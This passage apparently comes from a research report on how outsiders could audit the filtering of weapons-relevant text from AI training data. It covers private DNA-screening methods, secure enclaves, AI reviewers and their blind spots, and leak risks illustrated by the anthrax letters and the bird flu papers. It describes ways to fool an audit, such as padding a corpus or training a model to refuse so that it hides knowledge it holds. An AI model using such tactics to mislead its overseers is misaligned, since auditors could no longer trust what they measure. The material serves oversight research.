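An auditor of weapons-relevant text could work the same way if a trusted body kept fingerprints of known hazardous documents and had experts to confirm matches, but no such body appears to exist.

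### Hiding the list as well

SecureDNA, a free screening system for companies that make DNA to order, avoids the danger of handing out ordinary fingerprints of public material. It compares an order with a list of hazards while keeping both secret (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*).

The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and fingerprints each one. It then needs help from separate "key servers", which hold a secret number *k*. In simplified form, the steps for a piece with fingerprint *h* are:

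1. The manufacturer picks a random number *r* and sends *hʳ* to the key servers.
2. The key servers apply their secret and return *hʳᵏ*.
3. The manufacturer removes *r*, which leaves *hᵏ*.
4. A database that stores every hazard in the form *hᵏ* reports whether it holds that value.

(The arithmetic takes place in a setting where nobody can feasibly work out *r* or *k* from the results.)

The key servers receive only scrambled values. The database can detect which pieces matched but cannot read the order or even its own list of hazards. The manufacturer learns whether the order matched, but it cannot discover the list by guessing because the key servers limit how many pieces it can submit. No single key server holds all of *k*. In one arrangement, an attacker would have to break into three of five servers at about the same time to steal *k*.

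Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) later found weaknesses in the protocol, so even a system based on a sound idea needs independent testing after it is built.

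The method would probably scale to a training corpus. Cutting 400 million documents of 750 words each into overlapping 20-word runs would produce about 300 billion runs. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of servers could screen several trillion letters of DNA a year.

An auditor could measure recall this way. Suppose 1,000 documents on a protected list turn up in the developer's original corpus, with 960 in the removed set and 40 in the retained set. The filter's recall on listed documents is 96%, and nobody had to read any of them to calculate it. Recall on unlisted documents could be much worse, because the people who built the filter probably had well-known documents in mind.

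Matching also fails when someone rewords a text. "Let the dough rest in a warm place until it has doubled in size" and "Leave it somewhere warm till it's twice as big" mean the same thing but have almost no words in common. SecureDNA partly solves the equivalent problem by adding predicted variants of some hazards to its list. That is much harder with language. If ten words in a sentence each have two possible substitutes, the sentence has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions before anyone changes the word order. Even with DNA, Baum and colleagues expect new designs to escape screening eventually. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) already describes reworked versions of known hazards as a near-term concern.

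SecureDNA relies on the manufacturer wanting to avoid making anything dangerous. But a developer under audit may prefer that the auditor finds nothing, and could leave out documents that the search would flag. SecureDNA gives the manufacturer a signed receipt showing how many pieces were checked. An auditor could compare the number on such a receipt with the size of the corpus, but a developer could replace the omitted documents with harmless text to reach the expected number.

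### Sending questions to the corpus

Remote queries let an auditor ask about documents that aren't on any list. In OpenMined and EleutherAI's demonstration, the evaluator searched for text about *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The dataset combined ordinary web pages, a collection of instructions used to train chatbots, and documents from the UK's AI institute containing a lot of text about these microbes.

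The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data, then wrote and tested a search program on it. EleutherAI reviewed the program and ran it on the real documents. The program used a standard measure called TF-IDF, which in its simplest form scores a word in a document as

(times the word appears in the document) × log(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. A document therefore scores highly if it often uses a word that is rare elsewhere.

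The search flagged about 60 of more than 200,000 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary to the evaluator. OpenMined reports that 79% of the documents returned for "subtilis" were relevant, compared with 21% for "influenza" and 11% for "RSV". Many of the relevant documents the search missed were about products and laboratory reagents.

The evaluator learned that the dataset contained the text without reading it, as intended. Auditing the filtering is harder, because almost any web corpus will mention influenza. The auditor would have to search for documents that give hazardous detail, and a word search can't separate those from documents that only mention influenza.

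Although the method hid the documents from the evaluator, EleutherAI could still see the evaluator's questions because it had to read the program before running it. That is harmless when the questions are about influenza, but if the search terms came from a secret list of weapons topics, the auditor would be giving the list to the developer.

The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the right program on the right data. OpenMined left the problem of proving that a host has done so for future work.

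### An AI reviewer in a sealed computer

Special hardware can supply much of that proof. A "secure enclave", or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A developer could load its corpus into an enclave, and the auditor could add an AI model with written criteria for hazardous text. The model would check the documents against the criteria, and the enclave would release only agreed results, such as counts.

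Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how each side can check which program is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it fingerprints each layer of software before running it.
3. The auditor sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the fingerprints. The number shows that the report is not an old one.
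4. The auditor builds the same software from its published source code and compares the fingerprints. If they match, both sides send in their data.

The company that runs the computer would normally have to collude with the chip's maker to cheat. The proof is much weaker if the software is secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that an outsider then knows only that software with a particular fingerprint ran. The paper proposes testing the secret source code inside a second enclave and releasing only the verdicts.

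Trask and colleagues used an enclave for the Gemini test described earlier, which let Google and the evaluators keep their secrets from each other. But the team could not open all of Google's code to inspection, and the evaluators accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the software. The evaluators therefore had to place a lot of trust in the company they were testing, since it supplied the model, the computer and part of the proof. An auditor of a corpus should insist on a cloud that the company under audit does not run. No one appears to have published an audit of a corpus in an enclave yet.

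*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting the signed results in a public log, so that outsiders could check which audit program produced them. Outsiders still could not tell whether the program was any good, because an enclave will run whatever code it is given, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes.

### When the reviewer shares the filter's blind spots

A language model helped to choose the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*. If an auditor's model relies on the same technical vocabulary to identify hazardous documents, it will tend to miss the same ones as the filter. Suppose a filter missed 1,000 hazardous documents, 800 of which were plainly worded troubleshooting notes that the auditor's model also classifies as harmless. If the model catches 90% of the other 200, it will flag 180. Its recall in a test on typical hazardous documents would still be 90%, so the auditor would conclude that the filter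 had missed about 200.

No published test appears to compare how well AI models and experts grade real weapons-relevant documents. The closest tests from 2026 give several reasons for caution.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. The agents missed many hazards and refused some routine tasks. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. These agents were doing research tasks and had not been told to grade documents, so a model given good written criteria might do better. But *SciHazard* (2026) says models that grade other models' answers have a similar problem, because they lack expertise and rely on superficial cues. Its own grader, which looks up relevant information first, agreed with experts more closely than the alternatives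 did.

False alarms are common too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a check on a general safety classifier that had scored a very large training corpus. Of 975 documents the classifier rated severely harmful, the check confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code. The check covered only flagged documents, so it did not measure what share of harmful documents the classifier caught.

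A high score can also overstate a classifier's accuracy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports an F1 score of 0.94 for a document classifier, but Claude Sonnet 4 produced the labels, so the score measures how well the classifier matches Claude's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

A developer that knows which model will review its corpus can prepare for the audit by running that model first and deleting whatever it flags. The auditor should therefore choose the models after the developer has committed to a fixed corpus, and keep the exact criteria private until then.

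### Testing the trained model instead

An auditor could ask the finished model questions about weapons-related subjects. This requires no access to the training data and is by far the easiest of these methods to arrange. A low score suggests that the model knows little about these subjects, but it is only indirect evidence that the filter worked.

A model may score low because it is weak overall, not because of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues could rule this out because they had trained an otherwise identical model without filtering, but a commercial developer is unlikely to pay for a second full training run. The test may also be too small to detect the filter's effect. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will usually score within about 8.5 points of 25%. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered their model's score by 2.9 points, which a test of that size would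 probably miss.

The test questions may also be poor. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work. They take a low score on such a test as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find a high score very hard to interpret. Even so, a model can be harmless for reasons unrelated to its filter, so a low score does not by itself show that the filter worked.

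A model may also contain knowledge that its answers don't show. Marshall and colleagues distinguish tests of a model's knowledge from tests of what it will answer, and their own test, BioTIER, measures refusals. A developer could get a low score by training the model to refuse, without filtering any data. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can investigate this by briefly retraining the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, suppressed knowledge came back much sooner than knowledge filtered out of the training data.

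A high score does not prove the filter failed either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments that removed most text about astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese from models' training data. As the title indicates, general improvement can make up for missing text, so a strong model might answer questions on a subject its developer had filtered carefully.

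Auditors also cannot tell from a score which documents a developer removed. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly twice as many documents from the annealing phase as the weak one, yet the two models' scores differed by only one point on the main test.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer's filter kept 375 million documents and removed 34.5 million. An auditor wants to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter missed, and Ana and Ben are available to read difficult cases. The results below are invented.

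The developer commits to the corpus by giving the auditor one fingerprint of the set of documents it retained and another of the set it removed. A remote query, run in an enclave, checks that the two sets add up to the original total and that the retained set matches the records of the training run. The auditor then compares both sets with a protected list and finds 40 listed documents in the retained set. The experts who keep the list already know what those documents contain, so nobody has to read them for the audit.

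Next, the auditor draws a random sample of three million retained documents. People would need 50,000 hours to read them at a minute each, so two AI models from different companies read them in an enclave. At 1,000 tokens a document and an assumed 20,000 tokens a second, each model needs about 42 hours on one chip.

The auditor has already tested several models on documents that experts had graded, and picked the best two. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a similar process for the instruction data of Apertus, an open Swiss model. Volunteers labelled a sample, the developers used it to choose a classifier, and the classifier labelled the rest. The volunteers worked directly on the hosted data, so nobody had to copy it elsewhere.

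Both models flag the same 60 documents, and the developer accepts that all of them are hazardous. Each model also flags about 600 that the other passes. Ana and Ben split these 1,200 disputed documents and spend a combined 100 hours reading them, at five minutes per document. They judge 30 to be hazardous, 15 from each model, which brings the total number of hazardous documents found to 90.

Medical researchers can already have people settle disagreements between models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two models to help choose papers for a review. One found 67.5% of the relevant papers and the other 80%, so the researchers did not let either model exclude papers by itself.

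Disagreements between the two models can't reveal hazardous documents that both wrongly pass. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), researchers read 150 of the papers that a model had rejected as not being about biology, and found that 16 were about biology. A sample that small was enough to reveal mistakes because they were common. If only one in 100,000 passed documents is hazardous, a sample of 150 will almost certainly include none.

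The auditor can use the overlap between the models to estimate roughly how many hazardous documents both missed. Each found 75 hazardous documents, including 60 that the other also found, so each caught 60/75, or 80%, of the other's finds. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the hazardous documents. To test whether the mistakes are independent, the auditor has experts write 100 proxy documents in unusual forms and plants them in the sample. Both models miss the same ten, which suggests that they tend to miss some of the same kinds of documents.

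Using the higher miss rate, the auditor estimates that the sample contains 90/0.9, or 100, hazardous documents. That is one in 30,000 documents, or about 12,500 in the whole retained set. The true number could be higher if there is a kind of hazardous document the experts did not think to write.

The developer could then run both models over all 375 million documents, which would take 100 chips just over two days per model. At the same rate of disagreement, that would produce about 150,000 disputed documents, far too many for Ana and Ben. But the developer could delete all of them unread and lose only 0.04% of the corpus. People therefore have to read disputed documents to measure how well the filter worked, but not to improve it. (The auditor should still check that the deletions don't take out most of some useful subject.)

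These figures depend on the models raising few false alarms. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* rated 4.7% of documents as harmful. If each model here flagged the same share, it would flag 141,000 of the three million documents, and Ana and Ben could be reading for years.

Finally, the auditor tests the trained model. A surprisingly high score would be a reason to ask whether the developer had trained it on other data.

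| Step | What people read | What the auditor receives | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and count the corpus | Nothing | Totals and fingerprints | The developer, to include everything it trained on |
| Match against a protected list | Nothing new | Number of matches in each set | The list's keepers and most of the key servers |
| Review by two AI models | 1,200 disputed documents | Counts, and numbers that identify flagged documents | The chip maker, the cloud provider, the models' makers, and Ana and Ben |
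| Plant proxy documents | The 100 that experts wrote | Share that the models caught | The experts, to think of forms that the filter's builders overlooked |
| Test the trained model | Questions and answers | Scores | The authors of the test |

The developer is the hardest of these to do without. An enclave can prove which documents it processed, but it can't reveal a second batch that the developer used elsewhere. Running the training in enclaves would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current enclaves cannot handle work spread over several AI chips. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. For now, the auditor has to look for a second batch in the developer's ordinary records.

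## Does auditing spread the hazards that filtering is meant to contain?

The hypothetical audit in the previous section found 90 hazardous documents that the filter had missed. It thereby produced a list of those documents, which nobody had before and which an attacker would want.

An audit adds some danger, but probably less than relying on a filter that nobody outside the company has checked, especially if the auditors mostly read the data the filter kept. This judgement depends on several numbers that nobody seems to have measured.

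### Four routes to harm

A reviewer might learn something from the documents and misuse it. Rules on copying can't prevent this, because people remember what they read. A virologist could do the most with a hazardous virology paper but has probably read similar papers already. An accountant leading the audit would learn far more from it but could do almost nothing with it. The more worrying reviewer is someone in between, such as a skilled microbiologist who lacks one piece of know-how and finds it in the sample.

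A copy might also leak through ordinary paperwork. In May 2009 the US Government Printing Office put a 266-page document about the country's civilian nuclear sites on its website, according to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009). Officials had compiled it for inspectors, as a draft declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. *GAO*, a post on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that the White House had sent the draft to Congress with a cover letter calling it "sensitive but unclassified" before Congress's printers published it.

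The audit report could draw attention to a dangerous subject. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. An audit report is unlikely to have an effect that large, but if it names a subject that was filtered badly from a released model's training data, attackers could learn which model to ask about that subject.

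Finally, the audit might create a new sorted collection. The filter does most of the sorting, but the auditors add the experts' grades and the list of missed documents. They may also cause the developer to keep a collection it would otherwise have thrown away. Filtering software can drop each flagged document without saving it, but if an auditor asks to see the removed set, the developer has to store it.

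Steven Aftergood, who first wrote about the nuclear list, told The Washington Times (2009) that anyone could have compiled it, since none of the sites was secret. The FAS post says that publishing the list had no adverse consequences. Both points are somewhat reassuring for an auditor whose sample consists of public web pages. But Aftergood also argued that the sites had guards, so a reader of the list could not simply walk in. A hazardous method has no such protection once someone has read it, and the only remaining obstacles to using it are materials, money and skill.

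### How much hazardous text would a reviewer see?

The risk of spreading hazards through auditing depends mostly on whether the reviewer samples retained or removed documents. By the earlier rough figures for *Deep Ignorance*, about one in 5,000 retained documents was proxy text, compared with one in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed from the pretraining corpus. A reviewer who spent a minute on each document would come across proxy text about once every 83 hours in the retained set and once every nine minutes in the removed set.

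The proportion looks higher still in the second phase of training, which contained more science. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier upheld the flag for 4.96% of all documents, or just over half of those flagged. The table shows what different assumptions would mean for a sample of 500.

| Where the 500 documents come from | Share that counts as proxy text | Expected number in the sample |
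|---|---|---|
| Retained set, pretraining | About 1 in 5,000 (a rough guess) | 0.1 |
| Blocklist removals, pretraining, classifier threshold 0.5 | 0.94 / 8.42 = 11% | 56 |
| Blocklist removals, second phase, threshold 0.5 | 2.02 / 9.36 = 22% | 108 |
| Blocklist removals, second phase, threshold 0.0105 | 4.96 / 9.36 = 53% | 265 |

The last two rows describe the same documents, but the difference in threshold changes the result by a factor of about two and a half. O'Brien and colleagues chose the lower threshold, so "about half" reflects that choice as much as what the documents contain. They never measured the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work, and they think that many of the removals were false alarms.

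The paper's examples support this. They are twelve documents that the stricter filter stage had upheld for removal, two from each of six sources. They include a news story about oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. None of the twelve would obviously help anyone make a weapon. But twelve is a small sample. If a fifth of the removed documents were hazardous, a random dozen would still contain none about 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

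All of this concerns proxy text. A filter for real weapons-relevant text would presumably catch fewer true targets, but each would be worse to leak.

The removed set is also less useful for finding the most important failures, the hazardous documents that the filter missed, because it contains none of them. Auditors need it mainly to estimate how much harmless text the developer threw away and to calculate recall, and a rough figure is enough for both. Suppose reviewers read 100 removed documents and judge 11 to be hazardous. The true share is then probably between 6% and 19%. If the filter removed 34.5 million documents and missed 12,500 hazardous ones, as in the invented audit, its recall would be 99.4% if the share is 6% and 99.8% if it is 19%. Reading another 400 removed documents would expose the reviewers to about 44 more hazardous ones and barely change the conclusion.

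### The set that O'Brien and colleagues kept back

O'Brien and colleagues published their training data, filtering code and models, but "in an abundance of caution" they withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Withholding them protects very little, because the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and a well-equipped outsider could probably rebuild most of the set. Researchers can also apply for access to the proxy papers used to train the filter, which are a more concentrated source of hazardous information than anything the filter found.

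Withholding the removed documents still seems reasonable, because doing so has little downside. It stops people from downloading them out of curiosity, and anyone who wants them has to do some work. Other researchers can't easily check how many of the documents are harmless, such as those about basketball tournaments, but the twelve printed examples partly make up for that.

When the corpus is private, keeping the removed documents secret gives more protection, and a leak would do more harm. Most of the documents may still be on the public web, but an outsider has neither the corpus nor the filter and would have to work out what to look for. If specialists had built the filter to catch real weapons-relevant text, a leak would reveal the results of their work. The developer might also have bought some documents that are not on the web. Such a developer has much better reasons to guard the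 removed documents than O'Brien and colleagues had.

Outsiders cannot rerun a private filter, so if it removes harmless medical text and leaves in a whole category of dangerous text, they cannot discover this from published material. Keeping the filter secret therefore makes an audit more necessary, though it also makes a leak more damaging.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. He died by suicide in July 2008, before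 prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The scientific part of that evidence is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) describes a review in which outside scientists found that the genetic similarities were consistent with the flask being the source but did not rule out other sources. The reviewers took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

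If the FBI was right about Ivins, the case shows how vetting can fail. With a court's authorisation, a panel of experts, mostly psychiatrists, later studied his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance had officials known about it, according to CBS News' *Panel*. Ivins had named his psychiatrist on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her. Calling him a cleared scientist at the time of the attacks is a little misleading, though. An Army spokeswoman told CBS News that the Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and that periodic reinvestigations weren't compulsory until 2009.

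Ivins had live anthrax, specialist equipment and decades of practice, whereas an auditor gets documents. An auditor who turned against their employer after reading a set of removed data would still need the materials, the equipment and the skill to use them. One case also can't show how often insiders do harm, because nobody has counted the many people with similar access who harmed no one.

The 2001 anthrax investigation supports limiting access and recording it. Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, but once they had linked the spores to one flask, they could concentrate on the few people who had been able to reach it. They also cleared a former researcher at the laboratory, whom they had publicly pursued, because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. An access log like the OPCW's could likewise protect an innocent auditor after a leak.

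### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether the journals should print the papers. The board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

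The board had never made such a recommendation before, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The journals would consider the recommendation only if flu researchers and surveillance teams could still obtain the full details, so the government began looking for a secure way to share them. The government had not found one by the board's next meeting, four months later.

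Opinion had begun to shift by then. In February 2012, 22 experts at a World Health Organization meeting supported publishing the full results at a later date, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The 22 included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who were not neutral because their own papers were at issue. In March the board considered revised papers, heard from both scientists and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes.

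The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information. The minority thought that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that the benefits were distant. On 20 April the government sided with the majority (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*).

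The redaction plan failed partly because nobody had prepared a way to get the missing details to the people who needed them. Auditors would run into the same problem if they found something serious before agreeing on who was allowed to hear about it, so they need to settle that first.

Timing was also a problem, because Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in September 2011, before the board began its review. By the time the experts were arguing about redaction, anyone following the news knew which papers they considered dangerous. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to hide information late can be worse than never trying.

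The vote also showed how much expert judgement can vary. Eighteen people read the same paper and heard the same briefing, but split two to one on whether it was safe to publish. The board later described such assessments as "informed but subjective judgments". Auditors should expect similar disagreements about what to leave out of a report.

The comparison is limited because the bird flu results were new, so redaction could have kept them out of circulation for a while. A document that the filter missed is usually on the web already, so leaving its title out of a report only avoids pointing to it.

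### Caution and openness

Lewis and colleagues judge information by how much harm it makes possible beyond what widely available information already allows. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The most hazardous piece is the one an attacker would find hardest to discover alone, and it may be a practical technique rather than a striking result. When the hazard is uncertain, they favour caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it.

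By that standard, a single public document adds little, but a sorted collection could add a lot for some people. Lewis and colleagues point out that unsophisticated attackers may be stuck without information that sophisticated ones can easily rediscover. A government weapons programme could build its own filter, so it would gain little from stealing an auditor's sample. The sample would save more work for a small group with limited skill. Such a group could also put the documents into an AI model's prompt. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, supplying documents this way gave a filtered model nearly the same scores as an unfiltered one.

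Supporters of openness reply that the sources are public anyway. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, and copied methods from leading journals, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The group set up a basic laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it wanted. This case supports both sides. The group found the papers without a leak, so locking up an auditor's copy would not have stopped it. But it found the papers useful, and a better selection might have been more useful.

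Secrecy can also let mistakes persist. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers for safety, so few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use this case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. Similar mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in a filter that only its makers can inspect.

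Experts disagree about how freely to share hazardous information. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven people who work in biosecurity. One worries that acknowledging a danger can inspire an attacker. Another complains that the US government withholds some hazardous DNA sequences from the people who have to screen orders for them. A third believes that a few people have gained a great deal of influence by withholding information, and that they make too many mistakes to deserve that much trust.

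That last complaint would apply to an AI company that asked the public to accept its filter on faith, and to an auditor who did the same. Lewis and colleagues suggest disclosing hazardous information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. Showing the documents to a few reviewers and publishing the sample sizes and error rates fits that advice better than releasing everything or nothing.

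### Is knowledge the main obstacle?

A leaked document does less harm if its readers can't carry out what it describes. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the trial that Marshall and colleagues cited. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each worked alone for up to 39 half-day sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the web, and half could also use the leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off.

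Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

For an audit, the group without AI is more revealing. Its members could read most of the public web and did not have to pay for the laboratory, yet 71 of the 76 failed to finish in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. These results suggest that most participants were not held back by a lack of documents.

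The trial can't support much more than that, for several reasons:

- It was too small. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people finishing, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
- AI may have helped anyway. The people who had it were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.
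- The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the organisers supplied the materials. A real project would be harder in those respects, but a real attacker might have more time, more skill or colleagues.
- The AI models dated from mid-2025. Newer ones may help novices more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The trial's participants also had to find their own reading. None received a sorted collection of relevant documents, so the results don't show how much a leaked set of removed documents would have helped them.

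### Weighing an audit against an unchecked filter

If hazardous documents are less dangerous than people fear, a leak from an audit would do less harm, but so would a document that the filter missed and a model that learned from it. Evidence like that of Hong and colleagues therefore weakens the case for filtering about as much as it weakens the case against auditing, so it does little to settle whether a developer that has chosen to filter should let someone audit its filtering.

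Five quantities are enough to set out that choice. Let *f* be the chance that the filter has a serious gap, and *d* the chance that an audit finds the gap and the developer closes it before release. Let *M* be the expected harm from releasing the model with the gap. Let *l* be the chance that the audit puts hazardous text into the wrong hands, and *S* the expected harm if it does. The audit reduces the total risk if

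*f* × *d* × *M* > *l* × *S*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one filter in ten has a serious gap and an audit would fix half of them. If a harmful leak were as bad as a faulty model, the audit would be worthwhile as long as its chance of causing a leak was below 5%. If a leak were ten times as bad, the limit would be 0.5%. An audit could therefore be worth doing even if a leak were much worse than a faulty model, provided that leaks were rare.

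It isn't obvious which harm is larger. A model can answer follow-up questions and may reach millions of people, but anyone who has a leaked collection can pair it with whichever AI model they like. Nobody can recall either an open-weight model or a leaked collection once others have copies. A model might learn almost nothing from a few missed documents among hundreds of millions, in which case missing them would hardly matter.

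An estimate of an audit's leak risk should count only the risk the audit adds. If 50 employees can already open the removed set, five auditors gain access, and all 55 people are equally likely to leak it, the audit raises the risk by a tenth. The audit might lower the risk if the auditors noticed that the developer had stored the set carelessly.

The case for auditing retained documents is strong, because reading them can reveal documents the filter missed and gives the auditor very little to leak. At the rough rate of one in 5,000, someone who reads 30,000 retained documents would handle about six containing proxy text. The case for reading the removed set is less clear, because it involves far more hazardous text and mostly answers questions that a sample of 100 documents could settle.

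An audit has no benefit on this calculation if the developer ignores it. If the audit ends after the model's release, or the developer does not plan to retrain the model, *d* is close to zero and the auditors have handled hazardous text for nothing. The public might still learn that the filter was poor, but attackers would learn it too.

### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published a figure for any of the following:

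- how much real weapons-relevant text, as opposed to proxy text, a typical training corpus contains
- what share of a commercial developer's removed set is hazardous
- how much time a sorted collection would save an attacker who could already search the web
- how often people with access to hazardous documents leak or misuse them
- how often commercial filters have serious gaps, and how many of those an audit would find
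- whether attackers take any notice of reports about weak filters

Some of these will probably stay unknown, because leaks are rare, organisations have reasons to keep quiet about them, and researchers can't survey attackers. But researchers could safely measure the value of sorting by repeating Hong and colleagues' trial on a harmless laboratory task. They could give one group the open web and another group the web plus a collection picked out by a filter, then compare how far each group gets. Auditors could worry less about the samples they keep if the sorted collection made little difference, but if it doubled the success rate, even 100 removed documents might be too many to read without a good reason.
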